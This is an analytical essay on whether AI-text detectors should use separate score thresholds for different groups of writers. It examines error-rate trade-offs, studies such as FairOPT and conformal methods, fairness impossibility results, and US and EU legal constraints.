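Separate thresholds can give groups with the same ROC curve the same error rates. The global threshold puts group B at a different point on that curve from the reference group, and lowering group B's threshold by 0.5 moves it to the same point. This works whether or not the scores follow bell curves, as long as the scores of group B's human and AI texts are shifted by the same amount.

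Suppose instead that people in group B submit a chatbot's default prose when they use AI, so that only their own writing scores 0.5 lower. A threshold of 1.83 would still give a false positive rate of 1%, but AI recall would be 88%, so the group's AI users would be more likely to get caught than those in other groups. In group C, where the scores for human and AI writing overlap more, no threshold restores both the false positive rate and recall.

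### Who gains and who loses

The new threshold raises false flags on group B's honest writers from about 23 to 100 per 10,000, so they are no longer better protected than the reference group. It also reduces the number of group B's AI users who escape detection from 433 to 250 per 1,000. This helps the people who compete with those AI users, including honest members of group B, and removes the reference group's complaint that others can break the same rule with less risk of being caught.

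An institution could equalise the rates without any additional false flags by raising the reference group's threshold instead.

| | Thresholds (reference / B) | False positive rate (reference / B) | AI recall (reference / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 2.33 / 2.33 | 1.0% / 0.2% | 75% / 57% |
| Lower B's threshold | 2.33 / 1.83 | 1.0% / 1.0% | 75% / 75% |
| Raise the reference group's threshold | 2.83 / 2.33 | 0.2% / 0.2% | 57% / 57% |

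Which option is better depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a miss. If AI wrote 1,000 of group B's 10,000 texts, lowering the group's threshold would catch 183 more of them and wrongly flag 69 more human texts. That is an improvement only if a false flag is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss. An institution that considers a false flag ten times as bad should raise both thresholds, to 3.00 for the reference group and 2.50 for group B. Where a flag can lead to an accusation, I would therefore start by considering a higher threshold for the reference group.

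Detector scores for real groups rarely differ only by a uniform shift. In the BAID audit, Desklib wrongly flagged 8% of teenagers' blogs and 20% of blogs by people in their forties. It caught 49% of the AI versions of the teenagers' blogs and 62% of those for the older group. If the scores follow bell curves, a higher threshold for the older group could lower its false positive rate to 8%, but its AI recall would fall to about 40%, below the teenagers' 49%.

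### Setting and checking the thresholds

The institution first has to choose which rate to equalise across groups. The false positive rate is the natural choice where a flag could harm the person flagged, while recall, the share of AI-written text the detector catches, matters more where the main complaint is uneven enforcement. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) recommends measuring false positives separately by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task, then setting thresholds for each category. It also recommends restricting the detector's use where the errors are too severe.

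The next step is to score texts from each group whose origin is known and which the detector's developers did not use for training. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of the group's human texts reach. Estimating it reliably takes several hundred human texts per group. Measuring AI recall and checking whether a new threshold can help also require AI texts. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on social media posts about disasters, makes this check by comparing default thresholds with ones set on 6,000 separate texts. If a detector still performs badly with a suitable threshold, its scores do not rank human and AI texts well enough.

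A threshold also has to be checked on texts that were not used to set it. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors on 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts, with false positives capped at 5%. On another benchmark, the same thresholds gave false positive rates from 3.9% to 30.2%.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) is a good model for this check. It gave each detector a single threshold, set to wrongly flag 0.1% of 3,000 human texts from eight sections, such as news, recipes and reviews. It then tested the detectors on 7,521 other human texts and required 95% confidence that the false positive rate was at most 1% in every section. Ten of the 17 existing detectors failed, some perhaps only because a section was small. RADAR, for example, wrongly flagged just two texts, but both were evidently reviews, and two errors in 521 reviews are not enough to rule out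 a rate above 1% with that confidence.

The institution should repeat the whole procedure when the vendor updates the detector, because all the scores may change. A new AI model does not change the scores of existing human texts, so a threshold based on false positives can stay in place, but AI recall needs to be measured again. A threshold set for one detector cannot be used for another. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors at their standard settings on the same manuscripts, written by non-native writers before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Even the direction of a correction may differ between detectors, as the direction of the effect of professional editing did.

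### FairOPT

The most direct test of group thresholds for AI text detection is FairOPT, an algorithm that Jung and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in February 2026. It starts every group at the same threshold, such as 0.5, then repeatedly tests small changes up and down to find which direction improves accuracy in that group. A penalty applies if the group's F1 score falls below a minimum. The algorithm stops when the thresholds settle, every group meets minimum standards for accuracy and F1, and the gaps between groups are at most 0.2. These gaps affect when the algorithm stops but not which way a threshold moves.

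Jung and colleagues used 19,117 texts for training and 4,779 for testing, drawn from three public datasets (RAID, MAGE and SemEval) and split evenly between human and AI writing. They sorted the texts into 60 groups by length (three categories), formality (two), sentiment (positive or negative) and the personality trait a classifier inferred from the writing (five). They tested nine detectors, of which seven were open and two were small GPT models. They compared separate thresholds for each group with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with a global threshold of 0.29, which was chosen to catch as much AI text as possible with at most 10% false positives in training.

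| | FairOPT | Global 0.5 | Global 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 63.4% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gap in share of texts flagged | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gap in precision | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

FairOPT more than halved the gap in false positive rates between the highest and lowest groups, and barely changed average accuracy. Jung and colleagues report an average reduction of 27.4% across five such gaps.

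This is weaker evidence for group thresholds than it looks. The experiment grouped texts by their own traits rather than by who wrote them, so it cannot show whether language learners or any other group of writers would benefit. More importantly, it may not show that *separate* thresholds helped at all.

### The comparison that is missing

All 60 of FairOPT's published thresholds lie between 0.936 and 0.997, far above both global thresholds. A stricter threshold for everyone would usually narrow the gaps in false positive rates by itself. Small samples exaggerate this effect, and the test set has only about 40 human texts per group. If all 60 groups had the same true false positive rate of 10%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates, compared with about 6 points if the true rate were 1%.

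The detailed results support this explanation. Because half of the texts are AI-written, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply both error rates:

AI recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − F1)

false positive rate = AI recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

The table shows approximate results from these formulas for seven of the detectors on the MAGE texts. Each arrow shows the change from the 0.5 threshold to FairOPT's thresholds.

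| Detector | AI recall | False positive rate | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 98% → 81% | 17% → 3% | 0.43 → 0.49 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 92% → 66% | 24% → 4% | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| RADAR | 77% → 40% | 27% → 16% | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| SimpleAI | 69% → 58% | 18% → 8% | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56% → 38% | 11% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.49 |
| RoBERTa-large | 30% → 3% | 8% → 2% | 0.54 → 0.39 |
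| E5LoRA | under 1% → 0% | 45% → 2% | 0.60 → 0.36 |

Both rates fell for every detector, as they would with a stricter global threshold. Jung and colleagues highlight E5LoRA as having the largest improvement in fairness, but with FairOPT's thresholds it caught no AI text, and a detector that flags nothing treats every group equally. For Desklib, the most accurate of the nine, the gap narrowed on only one of the three datasets.

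The stable average accuracy is also misleading, because gains for three detectors almost cancel out losses for the other six. At a threshold of 0.5, E5LoRA and the two GPT models did worse than chance, with an average accuracy of 39%. With FairOPT's thresholds, they flagged very little, which raised their accuracy to 49%, about what a detector gets by labelling every text as human. The average for the other six fell from 76% to 71%.

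The thresholds' effect on RoBERTa-large is also puzzling. Jung and colleagues derived the thresholds from that detector's scores, yet using them lowered its accuracy on MAGE from 61% to 51% and left its F1 score at 0.07, well below the algorithm's minimum of 0.25. Their description implies that they applied the same thresholds to the other detectors. Scores are not comparable across detectors, so if they did, this would help explain why some detectors stopped catching AI text.

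The published results don't include a comparison between FairOPT and a single strict threshold for all 60 groups with the same overall false positive rate. If FairOPT still had smaller gaps between groups or higher AI recall, the improvement would be due to the separate thresholds. They may well have contributed something, because a detector's scores can be crowded near 1, where the difference between 0.94 and 0.99 matters, but there is no way to tell how much without that comparison.

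### Thresholds by length or genre

FairOPT sets thresholds by text traits, so an institution can apply them without knowing anything about the writer. Length is the easiest trait to use because a computer can count words without error. Genre is often known too, because a school knows which assignment it set and an employer can tell a cover letter from a writing sample.

*READER* found that several detectors were less than 50% accurate in some genres, even with the single threshold that gave each detector its best overall accuracy. But it chose both the single thresholds and the separate thresholds for each genre using the test texts, so it probably overstates how well separate thresholds would work on new texts.

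*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public detector that uses a separate threshold for each category of text. The user selects one of eight categories, such as news, medicine or legislation, and the detector compares the text's score with the scores of human texts in that category. If the user selects none, the detector flags the text only if it would flag it in all eight. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the measured rates ranged from 0% to 2.7% across categories, and the share of AI texts detected ranged from 83% to 99%. The differences in false positive rates could easily be due to chance because, judging by the rates, each category had only about 150 human texts.

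On unfamiliar material from the RAID benchmark, the same target still gave a low false positive rate of 0.7%, but the tool detected only 45% of the AI texts. An institution that uses such a tool should fix the category for each assignment in advance, so that staff can't try several until one produces a flag.

### Guaranteed caps within each category

Zhou and colleagues' thresholds resemble those of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past scores to limit errors on new cases. Suppose a school has scores for 999 human-written essays and wants a false positive rate of at most 1%. It flags a new essay only if at most nine of the 999 score as high or higher. If the new essay is also human-written and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and being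 flagged. The scores need not follow a bell curve or represent probabilities.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied this method to AI text detection. They found that scores varied strongly with text length, so a single threshold high enough to limit false positives at some lengths missed too many AI texts at others. They therefore divided the human texts into length intervals and set a conformal threshold for each. They set the thresholds using 5,000 human texts from each of four datasets and tested them on 2,500 human and 2,500 AI texts from each.

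Unlike FairOPT, this study compared a single threshold with length thresholds under the same cap on false positives. With a 0.5% cap on MAGE, length thresholds raised Binoculars' AI recall from 24% to 73%, but Fast-DetectGPT's only from 49% to 51%. On the researchers' own dataset, recall rose from 74% to 84% for Binoculars and from 52% to 69% for Fast-DetectGPT. Separate thresholds can catch more AI text under the same cap, but the gain depends heavily on the detector and the texts.

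The advantage can disappear under a very strict cap. When Cui and colleagues used the same method with Binoculars and a 0.1% cap on false positives, the length thresholds caught 46.7% of AI texts, while a single threshold caught 50.5%. A conformal threshold at that cap needs at least 999 human texts in each length interval, and they had only 3,000 in total, so a shortage of texts probably explains much of the loss. The length thresholds also wrongly flagged five human texts in the later check, compared with seven for the single threshold.

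Each threshold must cover a narrow enough range of text lengths to keep the false positive rate near its target across that range. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for passages of 10 to 100 tokens, with a target of 5% false positives. The detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 10.6% of the 10-token passages and 1.4% of the 100-token ones. With a separate threshold for each length, the average false positive rate was about 5% at every length, but Binoculars caught only 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that withholds a verdict at any length where the share of AI texts caught is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, the rule withheld every verdict up to 200 tokens, the longest passages they tested. They estimate that their simplest score, based on average log-probability, would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

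The conformal guarantee limits the false positive rate only on average over many possible samples of human texts. A school could set a 1% threshold with as few as 99 essays by flagging only texts that score above all of them, but there would be a 37% chance that the threshold's actual false positive rate was above 1%. The method described earlier, which needs 299 texts, reduces that chance to 5%. Neither guarantee holds if new texts differ from the ones used to set the threshold. Zhu and colleagues found higher false positive rates when they set thresholds on news, academic abstracts or online answers alone and applied them to other collections.

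Setting separate thresholds for short and long answers can narrow a gap between groups of people when answer length causes it. In the earlier example of short and long answers, length alone gave one group a false positive rate of 3.4%, against about 1% for the reference group. If each threshold wrongly flagged 1% of the answers it applied to, both groups would have a rate of 1%, and the school would not need to know which group each student belonged to. If one group's answers also scored higher than other people's answers of the same length, that part of the gap would remain.

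## What a separate threshold for each group cannot correct

A separate threshold cannot make a detector better at telling a group's human and AI texts apart. In the numerical example, group C's human and AI texts are two standard deviations apart, compared with three in the reference group. With any threshold of its own, group C will have a higher false positive rate than the reference group, lower AI recall, or both.

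| | Threshold | False positive rate | AI recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Group C, global threshold | 2.33 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Group C, equal false positives | 2.83 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Group C, equal AI recall | 1.83 | 9.2% | 75% |

Raising group C's threshold does less harm than lowering it. Suppose the group submits 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are AI-written. Raising the threshold to 2.83 prevents 212 false flags but misses 196 more AI texts, so it is worth doing even if a miss is as bad as a false flag. Lowering it to 1.83 catches 183 more AI texts but adds more than 500 false flags, and more than half of the flagged writers would then be innocent.

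An institution that raises the threshold for group C will catch only 37% of that group's AI texts. Honest members of group C are then as safe from false flags as anyone else, but they compete with more undetected AI writing. AI users in the reference group can also complain that they are twice as likely to be caught as those in group C.

### Equalising both rates by chance

Both groups can be given the same false positive and false negative rates, a condition that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equalised odds. Separate thresholds are enough when the groups' ROC curves match, as they do for group B and the reference group. When the curves differ, some decisions generally have to be made at random.

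In the example, the institution could lower the reference group's threshold to 2.00, which flags 84% of AI texts and 2.3% of human texts, and then act on only a random 44% of those flags. This gives a recall of 37% and a false positive rate of 1%, the same as group C gets from a threshold of 2.83.

Nothing improves for group C. The reference group's honest writers are no less likely to be wrongly flagged, and about two and a half times as many of its AI users escape detection. This is because adding randomness can reduce a detector's accuracy for a group but can't increase it. Hardt and colleagues show that the best available combinations of error rates lie on the lowest of the groups' ROC curves, so every group is limited by the one for which the detector is least accurate. In this example, that is group C at every false positive rate.

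Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because it shifts the burden of poor accuracy from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to find a better predictor. That makes sense for a bank that builds its own credit model. A school cannot retrain Turnitin's detector, although it can refuse to renew the contract.

Random decisions would also be very hard to defend in a misconduct hearing. If two students submitted essays with identical scores, the university could pursue one and ignore the other at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports that people have found randomised methods discouraging, and that "active" methods, which gather more information where it is needed, outperform them. For a flagged essay, this information could come from drafts or a conversation with the student.

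Equalising only one of the two rates requires no randomness. Hardt and colleagues call this weaker condition equal opportunity and apply it to the people who deserve the good outcome. In this case those people are the honest writers, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates, which thresholds of 2.33 and 2.83 already provide.

### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Identical error rates do not make flags equally reliable for every group, because the share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the group's texts AI wrote. If a detector flags 75% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written texts in every group, 89% of its flags are correct in a group where AI wrote 10% of the texts, but only 70% are correct in a group where AI wrote 3%.

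Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, which in the terms used here is

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × AI recall.

By the formula, two groups with different base rates cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and recall all at once. The next table shows this trade-off for a group that has the same ROC curve as the reference group but uses AI less.

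| | Base rate | Threshold | False positive rate | AI recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 10% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 89% |
| Group that uses AI less | 3% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 70% |
| The same group, equal precision | 3% | 2.87 | 0.2% | 55% | 89% |

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and equal precision forces unequal error rates when base rates are that far apart.

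*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves. For AI detectors, it concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.8 are AI-written; human texts have the same average score in every group; and AI texts have the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the detector is perfect or the same share of texts is AI-written in every group. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by a panel of experienced teachers.

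The conflict gets smaller as detectors improve. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can all nearly hold if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 99%, precision would be 99.9% in a group with a base rate of 10% and 99.7% in a group with a base rate of 3%, a negligible difference. At the error rates in the example, however, the difference is 19 points, so a teacher should treat a flag on a text from the low-use group as weaker evidence.

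*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. It first equalises error rates by randomising, then equalises precision by changing the stakes of the decision, which relies on people responding to those stakes. In a university, this would presumably mean setting different penalties for different groups until all of them used AI equally often, which would be harder to justify than the problem it solves.

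### Smirnov's impossibility results

If every group used AI equally often, the conflict over precision would disappear, but Group C would still have a problem because the detector does not separate its human and AI text well. Smirnov argues that for formal writers this problem is built into current detectors, because relying on how typical a text is lets them recognise text from new AI models but also makes them flag polished human prose. Smirnov supports the argument with three proofs and a large set of experiments.

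The first proof assumes that, for human texts, the detector's score depends only on typicality. Anyone who adjusts the scores without knowing the writer's group can then only choose a cut-off on typicality. Their choice of how much AI text to catch therefore also fixes every group's false positive rate. A group that writes more typical prose always has the higher rate, unless the detector flags at random.

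The second gives a minimum for that rate. If the detector catches a share t of AI texts, it must wrongly flag at least t − δ of the group's human texts, where δ is the largest gap any rule based on typicality alone could produce between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts it flags. In the numerical example, δ is 0.68 for group C, so a detector that catches 75% of the group's AI texts must wrongly flag at least 7% of its human texts. With bell curves, the actual figure is 9%.

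The third proof concerns the remedy. If AI texts and a group's human texts are almost equally typical, a detector needs information other than typicality to tell them apart. With that information, it can treat the group fairly and still catch text from familiar AI models. In Smirnov's experiments, though, the information was of little use for detecting text from new AI models.

The proofs are not surprising, because a rule that relies on one number cannot separate texts for which that number is the same. To check whether real detectors behave this way, Smirnov tested six families of interventions on detectors built from three language models. The table shows five of the interventions.

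| Intervention | Formal human texts wrongly flagged | Detection of new AI models (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing typicality from a trained detector's calculation | 5.5% → 4.7% | almost unchanged |
| Erasing typicality with a standard method, LEACE | up 10.7 points | almost unchanged |
| Training the detector to treat all AI models alike | 4.6% → 4.0% | almost unchanged |
| Penalising scores that follow typicality | 40% → 98% | 0.89 → 0.04 |
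| Training against a second model that tries to recover typicality | 21% → 32% | 0.76 → 0.16 |

The rows come from different detectors and thresholds, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Smirnov concludes that no intervention removed the harm while preserving detection of text from new AI models. That is fair, although two interventions slightly reduced the harm with no visible drawback. The third row shows the result for one of the three language models. On the other two, the same kind of training badly damaged detection or moved the false flags to newspaper articles.

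Combining detectors did not help either. The best weighted combination of eight detectors wrongly flagged 19.8% of formal human texts, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector.

Smirnov also compared 56 deployed detectors on how well they recognised text from new AI models and how fairly they treated formal human writing. None did well on both, although one, Fakespot, missed the fairness cut-off of 0.5 by less than 0.005. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.85, but this is much less informative than the lack of a detector that did well on both, because Smirnov left out 20 detectors that did badly on both. If no detector is good at both and the analysis excludes those that are bad at both, the rest must be good at one and bad at the other. With equal numbers of each kind, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.75.

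### What the impossibility results leave open

The first proof does not apply to group thresholds, because they use the writer's group. Thresholds of 2.33 and 2.83 equalise false positives between the reference group and group C. However, the minimum in the second proof still applies within each group, so the institution misses more AI text instead.

Smirnov's experiments similarly show that correcting a detector with labelled examples from particular groups can make it worse for any group left out. At a threshold that caught 90% of text from new AI models, one detector wrongly flagged 68% of formal student essays. Adding labelled human essays of that kind cut the rate to 42%. A more aggressive version of the correction cut it to 14%, but the detector then flagged up to 80% of essays by language learners.

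The results have other limits, several of which Smirnov states:

- They apply to text from new AI models combined with human writing from unfamiliar sources. On familiar kinds of text, the detector that flagged 69% of formal human writing at 90% recall flagged only 13%.
- The claim that any training method that removes typicality must also damage detection of new models is not a theorem. It is a summary of the methods tested.
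- A larger detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did not fit the main assumption. At its default threshold it wrongly flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles, but a new threshold brought this down to 16% while it still caught 90% of AI texts.
- With a simple classifier on top of an untouched language model, a few dozen formal human examples removed the bias against formal writers without any loss in detecting new models, although the harm could again move to other groups.

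I have some doubt about the main assumption because it fits worst on unfamiliar text, the kind the impossibility claim is about. A single direction in the detector's internal representation reproduces nearly all of its accuracy on familiar text, but unfamiliar text takes three to ten directions. Smirnov also describes typicality as the quantity the detector decides on, yet reports elsewhere that the typicality direction is almost at right angles to a linear approximation of the decision. The two could still be correlated in practice, but the discrepancy makes the strongest version of the claim hard to accept. There is still good evidence that many open detectors cannot be made fair to formal writers by adjusting their scores, though it does not prove that this is true of every detector.

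### Who belongs to the group?

Setting a separate threshold for each group only works if the school or employer knows which group each writer belongs to. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping texts by length and inferred style, but a threshold for language learners still requires knowing who the learners are. American schools have official records of this, but employers usually have no reliable information about an applicant's first language. Guessing it from a name would introduce a bias that a detector avoids when it is given only the text.

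Official labels also fit people badly. A student who passes an English test is no longer labeled an ELL but still writes the same way. Someone who grew up with two languages may fit either group or neither. Suppose the school's records miss a third of group C, so those students get the threshold of 2.33. Their false positive rate stays at 3.4%, and the rate for the whole group is 1.8% instead of the intended 1%.

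If the institution relies on people to declare their group, everyone has a reason to claim membership of group C. An AI user from the reference group who did so would cut the chance of being caught from 75% to 57%, and an honest writer from that group would cut the risk of a false flag from 1% to 0.2%. Members of group B would do better not to declare their group, because its threshold would be lower than everyone else's.

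People also belong to several groups at once. A student could be in one group that needs a higher threshold because of language and another that needs a lower one because of age, and the two separate thresholds do not determine which should apply. The institution could set a threshold for every combination, but meeting the 299-text guarantee in each of the 16 subgroups that Stowe and colleagues compared would take almost 4,800 human-written texts, and the smallest subgroups would never supply their 299.

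A threshold that gives the right false positive rate for a group on average can still give the wrong rate for most people in it. Suppose group C consists of two equal halves, whose human-written texts have average detector scores of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.08 gives a false positive rate of 1% for the whole group, but 0.1% for one half and 1.9% for the other. In Li and Wan's data, the implied false positive rate of Binoculars was 2% for elementary learners of English and 8% for upper-intermediate ones, so "language learners" is too broad a group for that detector.

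Finally, people's writing changes over time. Al Ali and colleagues found that more advanced learners of Czech wrote more predictable text. If the same happened in group C and its human average rose by 0.3 during a degree, a threshold of 2.83 would wrongly flag 2.1% of final-year work instead of 1%. A global threshold also goes out of date, but an institution with ten group thresholds has to keep checking all of them.

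### Different cutoffs in American hiring

Even if an employer overcame all these difficulties, setting a separate threshold for each group might still be illegal in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)) forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests, adjust the scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

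Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop a practice known as race-norming. The Department of Labor had been converting scores on a widely used aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. In an example from *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020), the same raw score put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that separating exam scores by race and sex broke the ban, and that a valid affirmative action plan would not excuse it.

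It is unclear whether an AI text detector is an "employment related test". Bent argues that hiring algorithms in general are not. Title VII does not define the phrase, but it uses the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere, which suggests that Congress meant something narrower by this one. The debates in 1991 were about ability tests. Bent also argues that the section containing the phrase would not stop an employer with a valid affirmative action plan from requiring different school grades from different groups, because grades are not a test.

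This argument works better when a detector screens cover letters, because the applicant is not taking a test, as in Bent's examples. Using a detector on a timed writing exercise is much closer to what the ban covers. If a flag cancels the result, a different threshold for each race arguably alters the results of a test on the basis of race. Group thresholds also look exactly like the different cutoffs on a single score that the section describes, whereas Bent was mainly defending adjustments inside a complex algorithm.

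An employer who won this point would still face Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racially unequal results. Bent thinks race-aware algorithms could still be lawful as part of a voluntary affirmative action plan, but says the answers are not clear. *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) defends banding, which treats candidates with similar scores as equivalent, and *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* urges courts to accept certain technical methods of reducing bias. An employer who relied on these proposals would be taking a considerable risk.

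Courts have been more tolerant of different standards for men and women in fitness tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court accepted 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women as equally demanding. One could also call two detector thresholds with equal false positive rates equally demanding, but the ruling rested on physical differences between the sexes, and applying it to prose style would extend its reasoning considerably.

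The section does not list language background, age or disability, so it does not explicitly ban a separate threshold for second-language writers. But a court could treat such a threshold as one based on national origin. Thresholds set by text length or document type avoid this problem because they apply to everyone who submits that kind of text.

### Schools and universities

The ban on different cutoffs covers selection for jobs, not the treatment of students. Public schools and universities must instead comply with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995), the Supreme Court held that every racial classification by government must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Bent notes that the analysis for public employers would be similar for other government uses of such algorithms, including university admissions.

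Bent wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 rulings against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which found their race-conscious admissions unlawful. The rulings also apply to private universities that take federal money, through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A race-based threshold for misconduct cases would be very hard to defend after those rulings, particularly because a university could instead raise the threshold for everyone or stop using the detector.

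A threshold based on school grade, assignment or course level doesn't classify students by race and should be much safer. ELL status falls somewhere in between. Schools already use it to decide who gets extra help, but it is closely tied to national origin. A lower threshold for ELLs would be far harder to defend than a higher one.

### Sensitive data in the EU

Under European law, an institution may not be allowed to hold the data it needs to set a separate threshold for each group. Data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and health, among other things. The Digital Omnibus extended the exception for detecting and correcting bias, which is now in Article 4a of the EU AI Act. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exception covers organisations that provide or use AI systems, whether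 or not those systems are high-risk.

The organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve the purpose. It has to limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. EU data protection authorities supported the aim of the original proposal but warned that it must not weaken the protection of personal data, according to Mondaq.

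These conditions suit an audit much better than a group threshold. An auditor can compare error rates by ethnicity, report the result and delete the data. A group threshold requires each writer's ethnicity for as long as the detector is in use, so it is hard to say when the bias "has been corrected" and the data can be deleted. A school also could not send pupils' ethnicity to the vendor. I read Article 4a as permitting the measurement and perhaps a one-off correction to the detector, but as a poor basis for permanent ethnic thresholds.

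Even where data protection law permits the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, EU equality law separately prohibits direct discrimination on that basis in employment and education, with limited room for measures that compensate for disadvantage. First language and age are not specially protected data, so thresholds based on them raise fewer data protection problems, although a first language can reveal ethnic origin.

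### The moral case

The best argument for different thresholds is that the same score is weaker evidence in some groups than in others. With a base rate of 10%, a text that scores exactly 2.33 has a 57% chance of being AI-written if it comes from the reference group, but a 37% chance if it comes from group C. One threshold for everyone therefore means a lower standard of proof for group C. As Kleinberg and colleagues argue in defending equal average scores, the innocent members of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant those scores.

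Suppose an institution applies one standard of proof. Group C would need a threshold of 2.74 to meet the same 57%, which would wrongly flag 1.3% of human texts and catch 41% of AI texts. The threshold that equalises false positives is 2.83, so in this case the two ideas of fairness lead to nearly the same threshold.

The 57% standard and equal false positive rates require different thresholds when groups use AI at different rates. If a third of group C's texts were AI-written, the 57% standard would put its threshold at 1.99, and the detector would wrongly flag 6.9% of its human texts. Honest members of the group would face nearly seven times the reference group's risk because other members use AI. Most people would call that guilt by association, and I think they would be right. An institution that sets group thresholds should equalise false positive rates and ignore group base rates.

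With separate thresholds, two people can submit texts with the same detector score and only one of them be accused, solely because they are assigned to different groups. That assignment may not reflect how a person writes, since some members of group C write exactly like the reference group. A higher threshold also helps the group's AI users as much as its honest writers, and could lead others to suspect that the whole group gets away with cheating. If the threshold depends on race or language, students also learn that the institution has sorted them before reading their work.

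These objections are serious, but a global threshold does not resolve them. It also sorts people by style, and it harms honest writers whose prose the detector misjudges. Chouldechova makes the general point that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a score that meets a statistical standard can still cause unequal harm depending on how it is used.

An institution can avoid much of the dilemma by using one threshold for everyone, strict enough for the tested group with the highest false positive rate. With a threshold of 2.83, the false positive rate is 1% in group C and 0.2% in the reference group, and nobody has to declare or prove which group they belong to. The detector then catches 57% of AI texts in the reference group, down from 75%, and 37% in group C. Where a flag can lead to an accusation or a rejected application, I think it is reasonable to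 miss those AI texts to avoid sorting people by group. If the remaining recall is too low to be useful, the detector is not good enough for that population, whatever thresholds the institution chooses.
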